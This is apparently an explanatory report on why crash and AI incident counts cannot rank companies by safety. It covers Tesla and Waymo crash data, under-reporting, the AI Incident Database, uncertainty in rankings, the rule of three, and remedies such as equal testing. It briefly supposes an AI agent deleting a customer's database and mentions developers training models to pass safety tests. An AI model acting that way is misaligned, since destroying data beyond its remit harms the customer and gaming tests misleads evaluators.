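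A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some makers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, but others may hear of one only if the owner complains and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates major crashes, gives the example of Ford, which had no way to learn about two reportable crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB concludes that nobody can be sure the Level 2 data are complete.

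Crash counts are uneven across makers. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counts 3,763 driver-assistance crashes for Tesla up to July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total, which leaves roughly 660 for all other makers combined. For the first federal release, in 2022, TechYes lists 90 crashes for Honda, 10 for Subaru, 5 for Ford, 4 for Toyota and 2 for General Motors out of 392, with Tesla accounting for most of the rest.

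Unequal detection could produce such a gap without any difference in safety. Suppose Tesla's drivers and all other makers' drivers combined covered the same number of miles with driver assistance on and crashed equally often. If Tesla learned of 90% of its crashes and the other makers learned of 16% of theirs (both invented figures), Tesla would have 85% of the reports. Tesla's drivers may well use the system more or crash more, but we can't tell from the counts which of these explains the gap.

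Tesla's monthly totals are hard to interpret too. It had 826 crashes in the first half of 2026, 73% more than in the first half of 2025. But Tesla publishes no mileage that outsiders can verify, so Electrek acknowledges that the crash rate per mile could be falling. Late reports also change the totals for recent months. Of the record 207 crashes in May 2026, 139 were missing from the previous version of the data.

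The public can't learn much from Tesla's individual reports, since the company has redacted the description of what happened in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Tesla also withholds the software version, so readers can't separate crashes on Autopilot from those on the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). Hill and Parkinson (2026) couldn't make this distinction for fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

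NHTSA has warned against ranking makers since it first published the data. In 2022 it wrote that "these data cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". NHTSA cautions on its current page that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, presented statistics on automated driving crashes in February, and the slides included a statement that they made no safety claims.

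NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, so crash counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Until then, a robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Now companies must report a minor robotaxi crash only if it causes a certain amount of property damage. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports by different companies. Both changes would lower the number of robotaxi reports even if the cars drove exactly as before. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, so almost all fall under the older rules.

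### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was also 82% lower.

Human and robotaxi crash rates aren't directly comparable, because Waymo reports even light contact detected by its cars, while human crash data come from the police, who never hear about many crashes. Waymo therefore focuses mainly on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both sets of records include. It then adjusts the human injury rate using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. This is the same correction as in the hospital example, with a recording probability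 of 68%. For example, a police-reported rate of 2.56 injury crashes per million miles would become 2.56 ÷ 0.68, or about 3.76.

Without that correction, Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the 32%, although the size of the gap does. Waymo applies no correction to airbag crashes because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

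The human and robotaxi crash rates also have to come from similar roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does four fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, and comparing it with the city average would make its cars look much worse than they are.

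Both rates must also count the same thing. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve an average of 1.8 vehicles each, so in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own crashed cars against its own miles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Abraham and colleagues compare their 1.67 incidents per million miles with a national rate of about 2.1 crashes, not crashed vehicles, though they urge caution for other reasons.

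### The insurers' check

IIHS researchers removed robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than adding the missing human crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) manually reviewed the crash descriptions in federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They discarded duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to have told the police.

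Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. That was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes, the overall reduction was probably between 59% and 75%.

The result depended on the filtering. If the 22% share applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the unfiltered reports would give Waymo about 5.8 crashes per million miles, compared with about 4.0 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate would then have been 45% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

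The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall, but their results for individual cities differ.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate for injury crashes | IIHS's estimate for all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
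| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not studied |

The last two columns cover different kinds of crash and different years, and IIHS had little data for Austin. San Francisco's low figure is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. Waymo's own rates vary little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71, so most of the difference between cities in Waymo's estimates comes from the human data. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by place and that a national figure of 32% may not fit every city.

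### What the comparison leaves out

Quartz (2026) reports two criticisms from analysts: Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result. It had 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. That difference is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

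The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. That makes it the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with robotaxis, but a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all vehicles. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, so the study is also a partial check on the correction for unreported crashes.

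Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. The empty trips probably have a limited effect, because the figures include people outside the car, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

All of these rates count crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

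Nobody can repeat this analysis for Waymo's competitors, because it requires mileage as well as crash counts. Although IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, compared with 89 for Waymo with and without a human supervisor, only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. The method also requires reading every crash description by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow. It fails completely if a company redacts its descriptions, as Tesla does for driver assistance.

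## What a ranking by counts can and cannot support

Comparing Waymo with human drivers required mileage data, an estimate of unreported crashes, and a benchmark from similar roads. People who rank AI companies by incident counts usually have none of these, and even the order of the companies depends on who counts the incidents.

### Which company comes first?

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in May 2024, when the database held 657 incidents. (A deployer puts a system into use, while a developer builds it.) Tesla had 39 incidents, Facebook 36, Google 28, Amazon 21, OpenAI 20 and Cruise 12. Another 23 had an unknown deployer. Surfshark's 2024 ranking, also based on the AIID, put Facebook ahead of Tesla.

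MIT's tracker sorts AIID incidents by alleged developer instead, and OpenAI comes first with 14%. That percentage counts only incidents whose developer is among the ten most frequently reported, so OpenAI's share of all incidents is probably lower. OpenAI may rank higher as a developer than as a deployer partly because others deploy its models.

The gaps between companies are small compared with the number of incidents individual contributors submitted. Four named people submitted about half of the 657 incidents, and one of them submitted 149. Tesla had 11 more incidents than Google, a difference that one contributor's interest in cars could explain.

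In Allmendinger and colleagues' November 2026 study of 1,901 incidents, five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the total. But the study covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator. In the wider set of 9,001 incidents, OpenAI has more than any of those companies except Alphabet, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. A ranking based on the 1,901 would leave out the company in second place. Allmendinger and colleagues list this exclusion among their limitations, along with the databases' reliance on media coverage, and they don't present their counts as a measure of safety.

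### The reversal test

Even if everyone agreed on the counts, the company with the most incidents might have the lowest harm rate. A simple calculation shows how unevenly incidents would have to be recorded to reverse a comparison.

System A has 20 records and System B has 5, but people use A five times as much, so A has 0.8 times as many records per use as B. If harms from both systems are equally likely to be recorded, A's harm rate per use is also 0.8 times B's. A has the higher harm rate only if its harms are less than 0.8 times as likely to be recorded as B's.

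The same test works for any two systems:

**tipping point = ratio of records ÷ ratio of exposure**

A is more harmful per use than B only if A's recording probability divided by B's is below the tipping point.

The answer is sometimes clear, as it is for Waymo. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while police recorded about 2.56 for human drivers on similar roads, which gives a tipping point of 0.26. Waymo's cars would be more harmful than human drivers only if their injury crashes were less than about a quarter as likely to be recorded. That is hard to believe, since Waymo reports even light contact.

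Tesla and Cruise are harder to compare. Tesla has 3.25 times as many incidents in the deployer table. If its drivers covered 100 times as many miles with driver assistance on (an invented figure, and probably a low one), the tipping point would be about 0.03, meaning Tesla would be more harmful per mile only if its incidents were less than about 3% as likely as Cruise's to reach the database. A gap that large seems extreme but may be real, because few of the thousands of driver-assistance crashes Tesla has reported to the federal regulator are in the AIID, and reporters covered Cruise's small fleet much more closely. Either company could be more harmful per mile, and the comparison would still be between supervised cars and driverless ones.

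For Tesla and Facebook, we can't even calculate a tipping point, because miles driven and accounts held have no common unit.

Uncertainty about exposure also makes the tipping point uncertain. If A is used between three and eight times as much as B, its tipping point is between 1.33 and 0.5.

Chance matters too, especially with only 25 records. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) compares two counts using the fact that, once their total is known, the split between them follows a binomial distribution, like heads and tails from a possibly biased coin. A has 20 of the 25 records, or 80%. The 95% interval for its true share is 59% to 93%, so A's expected count is between 1.5 and 13.6 times B's. Dividing by 5 for exposure puts the tipping point between about 0.3 and 2.7.

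In the invented example, A's harms are twice as likely as B's to be recorded, and its true harm rate is 0.4 times B's. An evaluator who knew the exact difference in recording would halve both ends of the range for the ratio of A's harm rate to B's, giving 0.15 to 1.4. That range still includes 1, so 25 records can't establish which system is safer, even with this correction. With 80 records for A and 20 for B, the corrected range would be 0.24 to 0.69, and the evaluator could conclude that A is safer.

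### How uncertain the ranks are

Chance distorts a ranking more when it includes many companies, because each company's rank depends on a comparison with every other. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examines this problem for British schools, Scottish health boards and New York heart surgeons.

New York published the death rates of named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Among the 17 surgeons Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined, the adjusted rates ranged from 1.04% to 5.45%. Despite this range, only five could be clearly placed in the upper or lower half. Critics had pointed out that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the state's list to the other within a year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reply that such movement is inevitable when people with broadly similar performance are ranked.

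School rankings were little better, failing to separate about two thirds of all pairs of schools and colleges even after adjustment for pupils' earlier exam results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conclude that a ranking can identify extreme cases for further study but can't be used to judge any one institution. They also warn that a low-ranked institution may seem to improve simply because its earlier result was partly bad luck. A company that tops an incident table one year may likewise drop down the next without having changed anything.

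Their way of calculating intervals for ranks was to simulate many plausible sets of results and rank each one. Bazylik and colleagues show that resampling of this kind can give intervals that are too narrow when several units are nearly tied. They propose a method for counts that avoids the problem:

1. For each pair of categories, calculate how surprising the split would be if both had the same expected count.
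2. Tighten the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.
3. Count how many categories are clearly above a given one and how many are clearly below it.

If two of ten companies clearly have more incidents than a given company and three clearly have fewer, its rank is somewhere from 3 to 7.

For the six named companies in the deployer table, this method gives the following 95% ranges, which should all be correct at the same time.

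| Deployer | Incidents | Rank among the six | Range of possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 39 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Facebook | 36 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Google | 28 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Amazon | 21 | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Cruise | 12 | 6 | 3 to 6 |

Tesla and Facebook each clearly have more incidents than Cruise, but the other 13 pairs of companies are not clearly different. Any of the five companies other than Cruise could rank first. The ranking is by expected number of records, so it includes all the effects of exposure and scrutiny.

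Such wide ranges are common. In an example from *csranks* (2024), which describes free software for these calculations, the United Kingdom's true rank on an international maths test could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

The ranges for AI companies are probably too narrow, because the method treats records as independent and real incidents come in clusters. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model had a clear rank when they treated every answer as separate evidence. But when they treated each subject as one piece of evidence, to see whether the ranking would hold for new subjects, many ranks overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. Similarly, if Facebook's 36 incidents came from five scandals, they would be little more useful for predicting its future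 than five independent incidents.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. With enough data, a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically clear and still not matter in practice to anyone choosing a model.

People check incident tables repeatedly, which increases the chance that they will see a misleading result. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one planned look. If someone checked 12 independent tables, the chance that at least one interval was wrong would be 46%. Monthly updates to one table share data, so the real figure is lower, but a journalist who waits for a striking month will still be misled more than 5% of the time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) introduces intervals for ranks that remain valid however often people check. The method is for AI models scored on the same test questions,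 so someone would have to adapt it for incident counts.

### What different claims require

Many useful claims don't involve a ranking, and some of them need only the records.

| Claim | What it needs besides the records |
|---|---|
| This failure happens | Confirmation that one record is accurate |
| There were at least 20 harms | Confirmation that the 20 records are genuine and distinct |
| Harm is increasing | Steady exposure and scrutiny, or measurements of both |
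| A is more harmful per use than B | Exposure for both, and at least a limit on how unequal their recording is |
| A system with no records is safe | Evidence that someone searched thoroughly |

If a company says its agent can't delete a customer's database, one confirmed record of the agent doing so proves the company wrong, however rare the failure is.

Interpreting trends requires more care because growth in use or scrutiny can raise a count by itself. MIT notes that OpenAI's incidents increased dramatically in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Use and press attention also increased dramatically, so the rise shows very little about whether OpenAI's systems were becoming more dangerous.

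English hospitals provide an even clearer example. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) studied reports by hospital staff to a national system. Staff filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005, when the system was new, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The number rose because staff had started using the system, not because hospitals had become dozens of times more dangerous.

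A minimum rate from records can sometimes support a comparison if we have a maximum for the other system. A's 20 records from 100 million uses imply a rate of at least 0.2 harms per million, or about 0.12 after allowing for chance. Suppose auditors carefully check a random 30 million uses of a third system, find no harms and conclude that its rate is at most 0.1 per million. A then has the higher rate of harm, whatever its recording probability.

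### When there are no records

The 0.1 per million comes from the same 95% upper limit, 3 ÷ *n*, that was used for the random samples of transcripts. Doctors call it the *rule of three* and use it when a treatment has not yet caused a particular complication in *n* patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons when *n* is more than 30.

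The 3 comes from calculating how high the risk could be before a result with no complications became surprising. If each of *n* patients has a risk *p* of the complication, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million conversations a year. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of them and find no harmful advice. The upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, so there could be up to 15,000 a year. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of harmful advice, their review is equivalent to checking 6,000 conversations perfectly, and the limit rises to 0.05%, or 25,000 conversations a year.

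We can apply the same reasoning to a database that has no entries for a system:

**95% upper limit on the number of harms ≈ 3 ÷ recording probability**

An empty record is consistent with up to 30 harms if the recording probability is 10%, and with up to 3,000 if it is 0.1%. If nobody is looking, the recording probability is zero and there is no upper limit.

*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary must be rare there, but we can be much less confident if only 10% answer. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

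Drug regulators already apply this principle. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in trials, companies should use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on its frequency from the number of patients studied. This can make a rare side effect look common. With 300 trial patients, for example, the upper limit is 3 in 300, or 1 in 100, even if the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

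An AI system that hardly anyone had tested would look similarly bad under this rule. That may be unfair to a safe system, but its developer could lower the limit by searching more, whereas under a ranking by counts, searching more can only make the developer's position worse.

### The penalty for looking

A company that expects to be ranked by its incident count has a reason not to search its logs. Whether it gains by publishing an incident it has found depends on three quantities. Publishing is the cheaper choice if:

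**cost of publishing < chance of exposure × cost of being caught hiding it**

Suppose each published incident costs a company $1 million in lost business, and outsiders discover one in ten hidden incidents. Hiding incidents then saves the company money on average, unless each discovery costs it more than $10 million. Ranking companies by incident count increases the business they lose by publishing, which makes hiding more attractive.

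The hospital data suggest that such rankings would also be uninformative. Howell and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between a hospital's incident reports per admission in 2011 and its death rate, adjusted for the patients' risk, although death rates are an imperfect measure of safety too. The rate of *reported deaths* correlated weakly with the adjusted death rate (0.16), perhaps because staff are less likely to overlook a death.

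Howell and colleagues also compared reporting with a survey of hospital staff. Hospitals where staff said management encouraged reporting had more reports (a correlation of 0.26), as did those that told staff what had changed as a result (0.20). Hospitals that punished the people involved had fewer (−0.18). These correlations are weak and don't prove cause and effect, but all three are in the expected direction. The paper's abstract also links more reporting to fewer lawsuits, but its tables don't support this, since hospitals with more claims per bed reported more harm. The paper's main recommendation, not to judge hospitals by their reporting rates, doesn't depend on the link to lawsuits.

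A serious objection to ignoring counts altogether is that if customers and regulators pay no attention to them, a company with a terrible record loses nothing, and one that hides its failures has little to fear from exposure. Publicity can improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries became less common after financial filings had to include each operator's safety record. They also cite an audit that publicized gaps in the error rates of commercial AI products, which the companies then narrowed.

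However, the mines had to disclose, and the auditors ran the same test on each company's product, so neither example ranked companies by what they chose to reveal. Both support publicity only where companies can't improve their position by looking less hard for problems.

### Better ways to create pressure

One remedy is to require reports of every harm above a fixed threshold. This makes harms more likely to come to light if someone checks compliance, and it makes recording more even among the companies covered. But companies may respond by changing what gets counted. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe reports that Californian hospitals discharged patients early, so that deaths soon afterwards didn't count as hospital deaths. The share of surgical patients in New York recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, after the state began adjusting surgeons'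 results for how ill their patients were. More of the patients may have been very ill, but recording more illness also made the surgeons' results look better.

Fines can also discourage the voluntary reports that engineers learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims often require opposite designs. It suggests a separate system for each aim. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

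Aviation also shows that a largely voluntary system can record most events. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's databases. Reports came from at least ten sources besides the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of them. The true total would then be only about 10% above the recorded one, so unequal recording could reverse far fewer comparisons. But a bird strike is easy to recognise, and an airline loses little by reporting one. It is harder to recognise that a chatbot has encouraged a delusion, and the developer has more to lose by reporting it.

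A second remedy is to test every system with the same effort. Suppose testers run the same 10,000 prompts on two chatbots and find 20 harmful answers from one and 40 from the other. Because the test gives both chatbots equal exposure and scrutiny, the second's failure rate on such prompts is about twice the first's, or between 1.1 and 3.6 times after allowing for chance. This is the fairest basis for a ranking, but it covers only the failures that the testers thought to look for, and developers may train their models to pass the test. Medicine also has ways to measure harm without relying on voluntary reports. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* lists reviews of patients' notes, analysis of administrative data and surveys, though it says current methods take time and struggle to detect change.

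The third remedy is to give companies credit for disclosure, which makes them less reluctant to publish. The *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary and legally non-binding commitment for software makers run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, encourages them to document their approach publicly so that others can learn. Rewarding the number of disclosures would encourage trivial entries, as happens when researchers farm CVEs. It would be better to reward the amount of searching, or the share of serious incidents that a company found and reported before anyone else did. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their securities filings.

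These remedies work best together. Compulsory reports suit severe harms that are hard to dispute, and protected voluntary reports suit near misses. Buyers who want to compare products should rely mainly on equal testing. Regulators can still penalise a company for a serious failure, for not fixing it or for hiding it, without penalising the company for the number of incidents and vulnerabilities on its record.

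### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who has to compare AI systems using incident records could take these steps in order.

1. *Write down the claim.* If it is only that a failure happens, or that there were at least a certain number of harms, check the records and stop there.
2. *Fix the definitions before looking at the results.* Choose the type of harm, the period, whether to count developers or deployers, and the smallest difference that would matter.
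3. *Clean the records.* Merge duplicates and count the incidents with no named company. Abstain if those incidents could plausibly change the order.
4. *Find a shared measure of exposure.* Abstain from comparing harm rates if there isn't one.
5. *Calculate the tipping point,* with a range that allows for chance and for uncertainty about exposure.
6. *Estimate how unequal the recording is.* Use audits, legal duties to report and evidence of how hard each company searched to set a range for the ratio of the two recording probabilities.
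7. *Compare the two ranges.* If the recording ratio is entirely above the range for the tipping point, the first system is less harmful per use. If it is entirely below, the first system is more harmful. If the ranges overlap, abstain.
8. *With more than two systems, publish ranges of ranks,* and put systems that can't be separated in the same group.
9. *For a system with no records, give the upper limit from a search.* If nobody has searched, write "not assessed" instead of zero.

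For Systems A and B, the tipping point is between 0.3 and 2.7. Suppose the evaluator thinks that A's harms are one to four times as likely as B's to be recorded. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator should abstain. Collecting four times as many records would narrow the tipping point to between 0.5 and 1.4, which still overlaps with 1 to 4. An audit that narrowed the evaluator's estimate to between 1.5 and 2.5 wouldn't be enough by itself either. With both, the ranges no longer overlap, and the evaluator can correctly conclude that A is less harmful per use, even though it has four times as many records as B.
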